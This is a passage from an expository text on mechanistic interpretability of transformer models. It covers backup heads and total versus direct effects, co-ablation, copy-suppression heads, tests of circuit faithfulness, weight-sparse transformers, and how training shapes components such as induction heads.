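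A total effect can also be larger than the direct one. Huang and Liu showed this in the run where their edit had changed the answer from 17 to 15. In a later layer, they partly undid the edit by replacing the output of one attention head. In a separate run, they replaced the outputs of the layer's other 31 heads together. Both replacements pushed the second digit back towards 7, and the answer returned to 17.

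| What they replaced | Direct effect on log-odds of 7 over 5 | Total effect |
|---|---|---|
| one head | 0.022 | 0.153 |
| the other 31 heads | 0.023 | 0.034 |

The direct effects are almost equal, but one total effect is about 4.5 times the other. When Huang and Liu held the outputs of the last two MLP layers fixed, the difference between the total effects fell from 0.119 to 0.002. The final rescaling accounted for almost none of the difference. They tried to repeat the test on twelve new wordings, but only one met their conditions. The others failed mostly because the model gave other numbers or no number. On the one that met the conditions, the difference fell from 0.147 to 0.010.

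They also found that whether an MLP layer increases or reduces the effect of the 31 heads can depend on another layer. On a second prompt, letting the next-to-last MLP layer react increased the effect by 0.011 when the last layer could also react, but reduced it by 0.012 when the last layer's output was fixed. We therefore can't call the next-to-last layer a backup or an amplifier without specifying whether the last layer can react.

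### Causes that single removals miss

In the case of the two heads, the results depend on which of them we remove:

| Removed | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| head only | 0.6 |
| backup only | 0 |
| both | 2.0 |

If we tested the heads separately, we would conclude that one matters a little and the other not at all. Removing the backup from a model that has already lost the first head lowers the score by a further 1.4, which shows how much the backup contributes when the first head is missing. Researchers call removing several components together co-ablation. The compute needed to test every combination grows quickly, because the 144 heads of GPT-2 small make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three.

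Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, relates backup heads to two problems that philosophers have long discussed. In preemption, one cause acts and keeps another from acting, as when the first gunman's shot makes the second gunman's unnecessary. Mueller classes backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption. In overdetermination, several causes act at once, and any of them would have been enough. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment, the bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, but not if neither had.

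Preemption is easier to discover than overdetermination. Once we know that a head matters, we can remove it and look for others that begin to matter. With overdetermination, removing any one cause has no effect, so we don't know where to start looking. For example, if two neurons can each raise a third close to its maximum on its own, removing either one hardly changes the third, and we might conclude that neither affects it.

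Mueller recommends activating components as well as removing them. If either of two neurons can activate a third, and both are silent on some prompt, switching one on will raise the third's activation. For the same reason, denoising can reveal an input to an OR gate that noising misses. More varied prompts can also help. In a narrow set of questions, a neuron for geographical terms and a neuron for political terms may both make a country's name a more likely answer, but other questions will show the difference between them.

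It is less clear how often overdetermination occurs. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated it in a large language model, although redundancy was common. The effects of similar components often add together, so that removing one has a measurable effect. But researchers usually keep only components whose effect exceeds some threshold, so they can miss components that each have a small effect. Mueller also warns that networks may represent some things more redundantly than others. If so, researchers would miss the components that represent those things more often, and the circuits they find would give a skewed picture of the model.

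Bushnaq and colleagues deal with combinations by setting a stricter standard. On a given input, removing any combination of the pieces labelled unimportant should leave the model's output unchanged. If two pieces cancel each other, removing only one of them changes the output, so both count as important. If two pieces back each other up, the output changes only when both are removed, so at least one has to count as important. They can't check every combination, so they use random ones and others that an optimiser selects to do as much damage as possible.

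The sentence "The princess lost her crown" illustrates what a weaker test misses. After "lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Keeping only six pieces of the model and removing all the others raised the probability to 0.895, but when an optimiser partly restored the removed pieces in a damaging combination, it fell below 0.0005. The six pieces aren't enough on their own, though the first result might suggest they are. They promote "her" but don't suppress the parts of the model that favour other words, which the first test had removed. A larger set of 150 pieces still gave "her" a probability of 0.443 when tested with an optimiser in the same way.

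A cause can also go unnoticed because it has two opposing effects. In an example Mueller takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder caused him to duck, and ducking saved him, but he would also have survived without the boulder. So even if A affects B and B affects the output, changing A may leave the output the same.

This matters for circuits, because researchers often keep only the components that affect the final output. In one published circuit for continuing numbered lists in the model Pythia 70M, a feature that promotes the next item in a sequence appeared to have no inputs. The search for this circuit had measured effects on the model's answer, to explain why the model gave the right next number. Mueller repeated the search to explain why the feature was active, measuring effects on the feature's activation instead.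 The new circuit included features that detect particular numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences.

Including every cause of every intermediate feature would make a circuit too large to understand. Mueller's search also found features for numbered citations, which probably reflected the texts used in the search more than the way the model continues lists. He suggests using more varied data and keeping the local causes that explain the most.

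### Genes, songbirds and mice

Biologists face similar problems when they disable a gene and see no change in the organism. Another gene may do the same job, or a wider network may compensate. The disabled gene may still have been doing that job before the experiment.

One response is to describe the system more coarsely, treating the gene and its backup as a single component. Disabling that component changes the organism, just as removing both heads lowers the score by 2.0. This shows that the pair matters, but not which member normally produces the effect. Another response is to describe the system in more detail and follow the gene's effects step by step, through the protein it produces to whatever that protein changes. But as Hall's boulder shows, each step can cause the next without the first making a difference to the last. Timing can also help by showing whether the backup was active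 all along or started only after the gene was disabled.

The zebra finches described earlier recovered their song after permanent damage to a brain region. When researchers ablate part of a trained network, however, its weights normally stay fixed, so it can't relearn, and any compensation must come from how its remaining parts already respond. A network that can't compensate immediately might still recover with further training, so a large total effect doesn't show that a component is irreplaceable.

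Li and colleagues (2016), whose study Hu and colleagues describe, used combined interventions in mice to work out how two brain areas support each other. The mice had to wait before making a movement, and during the delay, neurons in a region on each side of the brain showed activity that predicted the movement. Each side might have maintained this activity by itself, both sides might have done so redundantly, or each might have needed the other.

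When the experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the delay ended. Hu and colleagues conclude that either side can maintain the activity, and that the connection between them lets one side restore the other. If the experimenters had silenced only one side and measured the activity at the end of the delay, that side would have looked unnecessary. The comparison with a backup head is inexact because the disturbed side recovered its own activity, whereas a backup head replaces an output that is still missing.

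### Irrelevant or only replaceable

A component can have a small total effect and still be causally relevant, because causal relevance depends on the conditions. Removing the head that has a backup causes a drop of 2.0 if we hold the backup at its usual output and 0.6 if we let it respond. Both figures are correct, but they serve different purposes. An engineer who wants to make the model smaller needs the second, because the backup will take over when she removes the head. Someone who wants to explain how the model produced the right name in an ordinary run needs the first, because in that run the head supplied the 2.0 and the backup supplied nothing.

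Almost any component would matter if we disabled enough of the others, so we have good reason to state the conditions under which a component matters and check whether they ever occur. If the first head is inactive on some ordinary prompts and the backup supplies the name, the backup helps explain the model's behaviour on those prompts. If the backup acts only when an experimenter removes the first head, it explains why the model is robust to that removal, but not why it normally gives the right answer.

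Direct effects have a weakness too. To measure one, we hold later components at outputs they would not have produced without the head, so the final stream may be outside its normal range. This matters more when the fixed values feed into further non-linear layers than when the final scores depend on little more than a sum of contributions.

The size of the total effect also depends on what replaces the head. Suppose the backup acts only when no earlier head has written a name. If we remove the head, the backup writes "Mary" and the gap between the two names' scores falls by 0.6. If we instead change the head's rule so that it copies "John", it adds 2.0 to John's score, and the backup stays inactive because a name is already there. The gap then falls by 4.0, from 2.0 in favour of "Mary" to 2.0 in favour of "John". The model still favours "Mary" without the head's output, but not when the head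 copies the wrong name. An experimenter who only removed the head would miss this, while one who patched in the head's output from a sentence with the names swapped could find it.

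## Components studied outside the model

Later layers can cancel, magnify or reverse a component's effect, so an experiment on the whole model rarely shows the component's own rule directly. Studying the component without those layers avoids this problem, but the researcher then has to supply the inputs that the rest of the model would normally provide, and check whether her findings still hold once the component is back in place.

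### Reading what a head copies

We can learn part of an attention head's rule from its weights, without running the model at all. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed how to do this for small transformers that have attention heads but no MLP layers. Some of a head's weights determine how much attention it pays to each position, and the others determine what it writes when it attends there. If the head gives position j an attention weight of Aⱼ, and xⱼ is the vector at that position, then

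output = sum over j of Aⱼ × W xⱼ

where W is a fixed matrix. If we hold the attention weights fixed, W alone determines what the head writes for any given vectors.

Suppose a model has three words, represented by the vectors (1, 0) for "love", (0, 1) for "war" and (0.6, 0.8) for "peace". Like GPT-2 small, it reuses its word vectors to turn the final stream into scores. If W doubles every vector, attending fully to one word increases each word's score by twice the dot product of the two words' vectors.

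| Word attended to | Added to "love" | Added to "war" | Added to "peace" |
|---|---|---|---|
| love | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| war | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| peace | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2 |

The largest number in each row is on the diagonal, so this head copies the word it attends to. If W multiplied vectors by −2 instead, every sign would change and the head would suppress that word. With only two dimensions, the vectors for the three words have to overlap, so attending to "war" also adds 1.6 to "peace", whether or not that helps the model.

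In a real model, the table has a row and a column for each of about 50,000 tokens, so it has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues summarised such tables by their eigenvalues. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix multiplies a vector that it only stretches, shrinks or reverses. A positive eigenvalue means some combination of tokens raises its own score. The table above has eigenvalues 4, 2 and 0, which add up to 6, the sum of its diagonal. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model appeared to be copying.

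Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that the measure isn't conclusive. In a table with the rows (3, −4) and (1, −1), both eigenvalues are 1, but attending to the second token lowers that token's own score. A more basic limitation is that such a table is valid only if the vector at each position represents just the word there. In a deeper model, the vector also contains whatever the earlier layers have added.

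### A head that suppresses copies

The circuit for the two-name task in GPT-2 small includes heads that lower the score of the right name. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains what one of these heads does in ordinary text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier components favour "love" because it has already appeared. The head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely. In the two-name task, earlier heads copy the right name, so the same behaviour lowers the right name's score. Someone who studied only that task could conclude that the head's function is to favour wrong answers.

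To read the rule from the weights, McDougall and colleagues calculated, for every token in the vocabulary, what the head would write if it attended to a position that contained information about only that token. For 84.7% of tokens, the attended token was among the ten whose scores the head lowered most. They then checked the prediction in the running model, using cases from web text where the head gave an earlier token more than 10% of its attention. In 78.2% of these cases, the attended token was among the ten whose scores the head's direct effect lowered most.

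Predicting when the head acts from its weights was less successful. Its query should reflect the token the model is about to predict, and each key should reflect the token at an earlier position. With idealised vectors for both, 95.7% of tokens in the vocabulary matched themselves best, but in the running model the query and key also contain other information. When McDougall and colleagues recalculated the head's attention using only the idealised predictions and the words present, they recovered only 25% of the head's effect. Allowing for related words and fitting two extra numbers for each token raised this to 61%.

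Their best-known figure, 76.9%, comes from a different test that keeps the head's actual attention weights. They reduced its output to the part that lowers the score of the attended token, and kept this only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. They replaced everything else with averages. Then

effect explained = 1 − D(reduced head) / D(head removed)

where D measures how far the model's probabilities move from their normal values. If the reduced head left the probabilities unchanged, the figure would be 100%. The test shows that suppressing copies accounts for most of what the head writes directly to the output, given where it attends.

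The percentage also depends on the measure. McDougall and colleagues repeated the test using the model's loss, which is higher when the model gives the actual next token a lower probability. The reduced head accounted for 82% of the average change in loss, where increases and decreases can cancel out, but only 45% when they ignored the direction of each change.

### Large weights with little effect

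When the toy head attends to "war", it adds 1.6 to "peace". This might be useful, or it might be a by-product of representing three words in only two dimensions. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for such by-products in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They rewrote the model as about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, interpretable units and output scores, each a product of the model's original matrices.

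One example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the model has to predict "E" after "IN". Its score for each token is the sum of contributions from three paths. On its own, the direct path from the current token scores "Mrs" highest, the attention path scores "ely" highest, and the MLP path scores "ATION" highest. But "E" is the only continuation that all three score fairly highly.

The largest direct connection from "IN" leads to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. That connection can therefore only make the model's predictions worse, but it does little harm, because the other paths outvote it. To measure how much a connection matters, Turner and colleagues estimate how far removing it would change the output probabilities. For a connection that adds a to the score of a single token with probability p, the estimate on one input is

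effectiveness ≈ ½ a² p(1 − p)

Adding 2 to the score of a token with a probability of one in a million gives 0.000002. Adding 1 to the score of a token with a probability of 0.3 gives 0.105, which is more than 50,000 times as large. The connection to "utions" is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective connections from "IN".

Large weights can also mislead because they can cancel each other out. One unit responds strongly only to line breaks, even though they have only a small positive weight. Its largest positive inputs on the direct path come from positions in the text, but the attention path supplies almost exactly the opposite inputs, so the two add up to a roughly constant value. The unit ignores other kinds of white space because their large negative weights cancel the input it gets from attention in computer code.

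Large weights can be informative. For a unit that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights lead to sensible continuations and improve the model's predictions. But overall, removing the least effective connections first did much less damage than removing the smallest first. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. The remaining 15% is still about 50 million connections, roughly 17 times the number of parameters in the original model.

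Turner and colleagues had to run the model on about 537 million tokens of text to find out which connections were effective. The weights show what each connection would add in any context, but the other connections can outweigh that addition when the model runs. The AND gate's rule differs from the effect of its output when d = 1 in the same way.

### Running a circuit by itself

A researcher can also run a small part of the model, called a circuit, on real prompts and freeze everything else, usually by mean ablation. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) requires the circuit to give the same output probabilities as the full model on every input for the task. The circuit for the two-name task does not meet this standard, because it fails systematically on some ordinary inputs.

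The circuit's score also depends on the values at which we freeze the rest of the model. Suppose a circuit adds 2 to a total on half of the prompts and 4 on the others, while the rest of the model always adds −3. The model answers "yes" when the total is positive, so it answers "no" on the first half and "yes" on the second. If we freeze the rest at its average of −3, the circuit gives the same answers as the full model on every prompt. If we freeze it at zero, the totals are 2 and 4, so the same circuit always answers "yes" and matches the full model on only half of the prompts.

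A circuit can also produce the right output on its own without being how the model performs the task. For example, a model might have three components that each compute the right answer, z. The first and third add z to the output and the second adds −z, so the full model outputs z. If each component's contribution averages zero and we fix the last two at their averages, the first still produces z. So does the third if we fix the first two. Both circuits match the full model perfectly, so we can't use the match to choose between them.

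*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) argues that preserving a behaviour does not single out one circuit. Even a circuit that passes in both directions may not be specific to its task. Li and Subramani (2026) removed circuits for six tasks in seven models. Removing the components that a task's circuits shared could eliminate nearly all of the model's accuracy on that task. But removing one task's circuit damaged another task about as much as removing that other task's own circuit did.

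The toy network from *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* shows how much the choice of inputs matters. It computes XOR with two hidden layers of two neurons each, so researchers could list every possible subcircuit. Several subcircuits scored perfectly on the four basic inputs.

Testing a component on the four combinations of 0 and 1 isn't enough to identify the function it computes. For example, both |a − b| and a + b − 2ab give XOR when a and b are 0 or 1. But the first gives 0 whenever a and b are equal, while the second gives 0.5 when both are 0.5 and −180 when both are 10.

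The researchers therefore added noise to the inputs and tried larger ones, such as 0 and 10 instead of 0 and 1. The subcircuits began to disagree with the full network, but the two best candidates remained hard to tell apart. When the researchers retrained the network with almost no noise in its training data, the subcircuits behaved very differently from one another away from the four basic inputs. One matched the full network better under noise and another on larger inputs, so neither was better overall. Some gave correct answers more often than the full network on certain noisy inputs, which makes them worse descriptions of it.

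When neurons inside the network were changed within their normal range, one candidate predicted the full network's responses slightly better than the other. But pushing neurons outside the circuit far beyond their normal values changed the network's output in ways that neither candidate predicted. The excluded neurons had little effect under normal conditions, so leaving them out was reasonable only under those conditions.

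### Transformers trained with few connections

Circuits might be easier to separate if a model were trained to have fewer connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

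Researchers tested sparse language models on 20 tasks that each required choosing between two next tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could reach a target loss with all activations outside it fixed at their averages over the training text. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in dense models with similar overall performance. Because the search kept only circuits that met the target, meeting it is not independent evidence that a circuit is sufficient for its task. But when the researchers removed only the circuit from the model, performance on the task fell sharply.

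The circuit for closing strings has only 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another detects which kind it is. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string. The main components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and this task uses 9 of them.

Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. Its first attention head pays roughly equal attention to every earlier token and averages a signal for opening brackets, so that

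signal ≈ opening brackets / number of tokens

A later head applies a threshold to this signal. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. One opening bracket among 10 tokens gives 0.1, so the model closes a flat list with one bracket. Two among 10 tokens give 0.2, so it closes a nested list with two. But two among 40 tokens give only 0.05, so we would expect the model to close a long nested list with only one bracket.

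Gao and colleagues restored all the other parts of the sparse model and confirmed that it wrongly closed only one bracket on long nested lists. They also caused the opposite error by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list, which made the model close two brackets. This is stronger evidence than a good score on the original task, because they had used the circuit to predict a specific error on inputs unlike those used to find it. Dense models of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists. They may count brackets in the same way, although other counting methods could fail there too.

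The bracket circuit's 6 main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and parts that Gao and colleagues left out of their description add another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without examples of the task. They also found that only some nodes kept the same meaning throughout the training text.

Drori (2026) reproduced the main results in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, but argued that the search can "find" circuits that were not present in the original model. In the example with three components, the search could return the first component alone, although the second normally cancels it. Drori concludes that researchers should not judge circuits only by their size and performance. Gao and colleagues also consider freezing components at their averages an imperfect test. Drori's criticism does not undo the successful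 prediction about long lists, but each circuit needs evidence of that kind.

Single weights may also be easier to interpret in sparse models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes a method that removes one weight at a time, records where in a collection of text the removal changes what the model does, and produces an explanation with a score. The method worked for a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models but for far fewer in dense ones. The explanations depend on the rest of the model because they describe when removing a weight changes the model's behaviour.

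Removing weights after training does not necessarily have the same benefit. In *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), pruning a transformer that classifies images divided its weights into more distinct groups, but the circuits for individual classes were no smaller and shared just as many parts. The researchers compared the pruned models with an unpruned one that had also had further training, to separate the effect of pruning from that of the training that usually follows it. Gao and colleagues report that their sparsely trained models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability.

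### Moving layers and activations

An experimenter can also change a component's place in the system instead of freezing its surroundings. Swapping two layers changes their inputs but not their rules. Suppose the residual stream is a single number that starts at 1. One layer adds 1, and the next adds whatever value it receives, so the stream goes from 1 to 2 to 4. In the opposite order, it goes from 1 to 2 to 3. Deleting the layer that adds 1 lowers the original output from 4 to 2, even though that layer added only 1.

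Two layers can both affect the output even if swapping them doesn't, because they may use separate parts of the residual stream. According to Elhage and colleagues, an attention head typically works with only 64 or 128 of the stream's dimensions, so two heads can easily write to different parts of it and hardly interact. Swapping layers tests whether the output depends on their order, while deleting a layer tests whether the output depends on its presence. Both results also depend on what later layers do with the changed stream.

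Moving a component between models raises a further problem. Elhage and colleagues point out that we can rotate a transformer's residual stream without changing its behaviour, as long as we also rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it. Two models could therefore compute exactly the same thing while storing information in different directions. If model 2's stream is R times model 1's, where R is the rotation, then a layer f from model 1 has to become

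f′(x) = R f(R⁻¹x)

to do the same job in model 2. For example, suppose one model stores the kind of quotation mark in the first entry of its stream and the depth of brackets in the second, while the other model stores them the other way round. A head that reads the first entry would receive the bracket depth after an uncorrected move. Its failure would tell us nothing about whether the two models use the same method.

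Gao and colleagues started with an existing four-layer dense model and trained a sparse model to go with it, along with "bridges" that convert activations between the two models in both directions before every attention and MLP layer. They also ran mixtures of the two models, switching from one to the other at a bridge, and trained the sparse model so that these mixtures gave nearly the same outputs as the dense model.

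They could then make a change in the sparse model and carry it over to the dense one. If s is the sparse model's normal activation, s′ is the altered one and B is the matrix that translates back, then

new dense activation = old dense activation + B(s′ − s)

In one test, the prompt contained a string that opened with a double quotation mark. Setting the sparse model's channel for the kind of mark to its value for a single one, then carrying the change over the bridge, made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In another test, the prompt ended in "return True", which a new line should follow. Changing a channel to resemble its value after "while True", which a colon should follow, made a colon more likely in the dense model, but the effect was smaller.

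Both predictions came from the sparse model, and Gao and colleagues checked them in the dense model with all its layers running. But they transferred changes in activations, not whole components, and they had trained the sparse model to match the dense one. The tests therefore don't show that separately trained models have interchangeable parts. They also don't show that the dense model normally uses the same circuit, because a translated change could produce the predicted effect through a different circuit, as with the dormant pathways described earlier.

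### Inputs that a dataset misses

An advantage of reading weights is that it covers inputs that ordinary text seldom supplies. Suppose a head in a one-layer model attends to "keep" and helps to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". How much attention it pays to "keep" can depend on whether the current word is "in" or "at", but what it writes depends only on "keep". If its attention is 0.5 from "in" and 0.4 from "at", and attending fully to "keep" adds 3 to "mind" and 2 to "bay", its contributions are

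| Current word | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| in | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| at | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The head therefore also favours "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Someone who looked only for good completions in ordinary text would probably miss this. The head's contribution follows from the arithmetic, but the direct path from "in" could lower the score of "bay" and hide the error. Elhage and colleagues found many such "bugs" in the weights of one-layer models but did not measure how much they harm the models' predictions.

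Testing every token can also reveal the limits of a description. In GPT-2 small, many of the tokens that the copy-suppression head did not suppress were common function words such as "of", "the" and "their". Testing only a small sample of names and nouns would have made the rule look more general than it is.

Weights can also help researchers find heads worth studying. McDougall and colleagues applied their test of matching queries and keys to every head in GPT-2 medium. Two heads stood out in the weights, and both were among the three that pushed hardest against the right name when the model performed the two-name task. The test found these heads even though McDougall and colleagues had not worked out the full mechanism in this larger model.

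## How training ties a component to the rest of the model

We can learn what rule a component follows by reading its weights, but not why it follows that rule rather than another. So someone who asks why a component gave a certain output may want to know what made it give that output now, or how it came to follow a rule that gives that output for that input.

### Triggering and structuring causes

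The philosopher Fred Dretske separated these questions in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, illustrate his distinction with a garage door that opens as the day gets warmer. The heat bends a metal strip in a thermostat, which closes a circuit and starts the door's motor. The rise in temperature is the triggering cause, but it doesn't explain why the thermostat is connected to the garage door rather than to the furnace or the doorbell. The structuring cause is whatever led the owner to wire it that way, perhaps a wish to cool the house, let the dog out or play a joke. *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* gives the example of a computer mouse. Moving the mouse is the triggering cause of the cursor's movement, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

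Dretske wanted to show how the meaning of an internal state could help explain behaviour. He says a state indicates a condition when the two are reliably correlated. Suppose a rat gets food for pressing a lever, but only when a light is on. Some of its brain states already indicate the light before training, and training makes one of them cause pressing. If the food had not depended on the light, that state would not have come to cause pressing. What the state indicates therefore helps explain why it causes pressing rather than some other movement. According to Dretske, the state thereby acquires the function of indicating the light, and so comes to represent it.

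Animals often learn by strengthening connections they already have, whereas an electrician adds a new wire. In the sea slug *Aplysia*, pairing activity in one touch-sensitive neuron with a shock to the tail strengthens that neuron's effect on gill withdrawal, but not the effect of another touch-sensitive neuron whose activity was unpaired. Lockery and Stich think this fits Dretske's account, as long as what the neuron indicates explains why its connection grew stronger and the other's did not. Training a neural network also adjusts the strength of existing connections.

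### What gradient descent responds to

Networks usually learn by gradient descent. The loss, L, measures how wrong the network's output is, and each step of training changes every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. If y is a component's output, w is one of its parameters and η is the step size, then

change in w = −η × (∂L/∂y) × (∂y/∂w)

The last factor measures how the component's output changes with w, and it depends only on the component and its input. The factor before it measures how the loss changes with the component's output. This factor depends on the rest of the model, so two identical components that receive the same input can get different updates in different models.

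Take a component with one weight, whose output later parts multiply by g and add to a contribution r from elsewhere:

y = w·x

out = g·y + r

L = ½(out − t)²

where t is the target. The update is then

change in w = η × (t − out) × g × x

Let x and t both be 1, and hold g and r fixed while w trains.

| g | r | w after training | out after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
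| 0 | 0 | its starting value | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The component's input and the network's target are the same in every row. Tested by itself, a component with w = −1 seems to have learned the task backwards, because it turns 1 into −1. Only the later sign flip explains the negative weight. When g is 0, the component cannot affect the loss, so it receives no update from the loss. When r is 1, the rest of the network already produces the right answer, so the component learns to contribute nothing.

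A weak later connection also slows learning. Each step multiplies the distance between w and its final value by 1 − ηg². With a step size η of 0.1, w moves a tenth of the remaining distance per step if g is 1, but only a thousandth if g is 0.1.

We can now see how indication affects training. When w is 0, the output is just r, so over many examples

average change in w = ηg × average of (t − r)x

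Let g be 1 and r be 0. Let x be 1 when the rat's light is on and −1 when it is off, each half the time, and let t be 1 when pressing is rewarded and −1 when it isn't. If pressing is rewarded only when the light is on, t always equals x, the average is 1 and the weight grows. If reward is unrelated to the light, the average is 0. So the weight grows because x indicates when pressing is rewarded, much as Dretske claims. But indication isn't enough, because if another component already supplies the right answer, so that r = t, the average is 0 however reliable x is.

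This calculation gives the same weight under different accounts of what the component represents, so we can't use it to choose between them. Lockery and Stich describe a bird that learns to avoid monarch butterflies, most of which taste foul. The state that makes it avoid them also responds to viceroys, which look like monarchs but taste fine. Suppose 80% of the butterflies that trigger the state taste foul and have a target of −1, and the rest have a target of 0. With g = 1 and r = 0, the weight goes to −0.8 whether we call the state a detector of monarchs, of foul-tasting monarchs, or of monarchs and viceroys.

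Dretske would say that the state represents the foul-tasting monarchs, because they led to the learning. Lockery and Stich object that the state in a rat rewarded for only some of its presses would then represent only the flashes of light that led to food. If the state instead represents everything that triggers it, it can never misrepresent anything. Godfrey-Smith (1992) also argues in *Indication and adaptation* that Dretske's attempt to explain representation by combining correlation and function fails. These objections are a problem for claims about what a component represents, but the correlation still explains the weight.

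### Parts that train together

In a real model, g changes during training too. In the example, with x = 1 and r = 0,

change in g = η × (t − out) × w

If w starts at 0.3 and g at 0.1, small steps take them to about 1.02 and 0.98. If w starts at −0.3 instead, g soon also becomes negative, and they end at about −1.02 and −0.98. Both networks give an output of 1. But if we move w from one trained network to the other, the output becomes −1.

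So whether a different w would have changed the output depends on when we imagine changing it. Reversing its sign in the finished network reverses the answer, but reversing it at the start of training leaves the final answer the same, because g adapts. When researchers make swaps in finished models, they test only the effect of a change made after training.

Training two parts together can also make a behaviour appear suddenly. If w and g both start at 0, neither ever changes, because each one's update is proportional to the other's value. If both start at 0.01 and the step size is 0.1, the output is still below 0.1 after 36 steps but above 0.9 after 59. Every step uses the same example, so the timing of the rise can't be explained by a change in the data.

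### Following heads through training

Induction heads depend on a head in an earlier layer. When a text contains A followed by B, and later A again, an induction head predicts B. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that this takes two layers. A head in the earlier layer copies information about A to the position of B, and a head in the later layer uses it to find B from the second A. The information at B helps with this task only if a later head uses it, and the later head can't find B without that information.

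Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, tracked the attention heads of three language models, Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, across ten checkpoints each. Xu counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the correct position at least 50 times as strongly as uniform attention would. All three models had induction heads early in training, but some of them differed from those at the end. Only 29% to 33% of the heads in either the earliest or the final group were in both. The overlap was low in OLMo 1B because more heads joined the group, while in the other two models some strong early heads also dropped out.

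Some of the heads that dropped out became attention sinks, which attend mostly to the first token whatever the text. The others became duplicate-token heads, which attend to an earlier copy of the current token. Xu set heads to zero in the finished models and measured how accurately the models completed repeated pairs in random text.

| Heads set to zero | Pattern early in training | Final pattern | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
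|---|---|---|---|
| three in Pythia | induction | attention sink | +0.3 |
| one in OLMoE | induction | attention sink | −0.3 |
| another in OLMoE | induction | duplicate-token | −3.1 |
| a third in OLMoE | duplicate-token | duplicate-token | −3.2 |

When the Pythia heads were still induction heads, removing them lowered performance by 10.2 points. By the end of training, they made no measurable contribution to the task. The OLMoE head that became a duplicate-token head still mattered, even though its attention to the induction position had fallen from 156 times the uniform level to the uniform level. Xu suggests that this head changed roles within the circuit instead of dropping out of it, because finding the earlier copy is a step in induction. The head in the last row supports this, because it was never an induction head. But only OLMoE had heads that changed in this way, and Xu tested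 only one artificial task.

The Pythia heads may have lost their role because other parts had come to do the job, which is also why w goes to 0 when r is 1. Xu's experiments don't test whether this happened to the heads. Xu also found no attention sinks in the first two layers of any model at any checkpoint, and attributes this to the architecture rather than to learning. But the result would be the same if the architecture allowed sinks there and training never favoured them.

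*Time Course MechInterp* (2025) reports that attention heads often move between inactive, specialised and more general roles during training. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, studied function-vector heads, whose outputs encode which task the examples in a prompt demonstrate. In seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the strongest function-vector heads had earlier behaved like induction heads, and the old behaviour faded as the new one grew. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the opposite direction.

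Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism. Another possible explanation is that function-vector heads do both jobs, and their induction scores fall only because their attention is more divided. However, removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still made the models much worse at learning tasks from examples, which counts against this explanation. Some function-vector heads never behaved like induction heads, so induction can't be a necessary stage for every head. Removing induction heads during training and checking whether function-vector heads still form would test the conjecture directly, but Yin and Steinhardt leave this to future work.

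### Changing the training data

Checkpoints show when a component changed, but to find out what caused the change, researchers have to intervene on training. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, first estimated how much each passage of training text contributed to a particular head. If s measures how strongly the head shows the behaviour of interest, their score is

influence = −(gradient of loss on the passage) · H⁻¹ (gradient of s)

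Both gradients are taken with respect to the head's own parameters only, and H⁻¹ corrects for the curvature of the loss. The score is positive if training on the passage should strengthen the behaviour.

They then retrained Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, leaving out or duplicating the most influential passages, at most 10% of the total. Leaving them out delayed or weakened the formation of induction heads, and duplicating them sped it up. Doing the same with random passages had little effect. The influential passages were often highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX or strings of meaningless characters.

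The induction heads eventually reached similar strength with or without the influential passages. These passages therefore help explain why the heads formed when they did rather than later, but not why they formed at all. Induction scores still rose when Chen and colleagues masked 95% of the training samples in the relevant period. The heads also formed suddenly, although influential passages were spread evenly through training. The example with two small weights shows how a steady supply of similar data can produce a sudden change.

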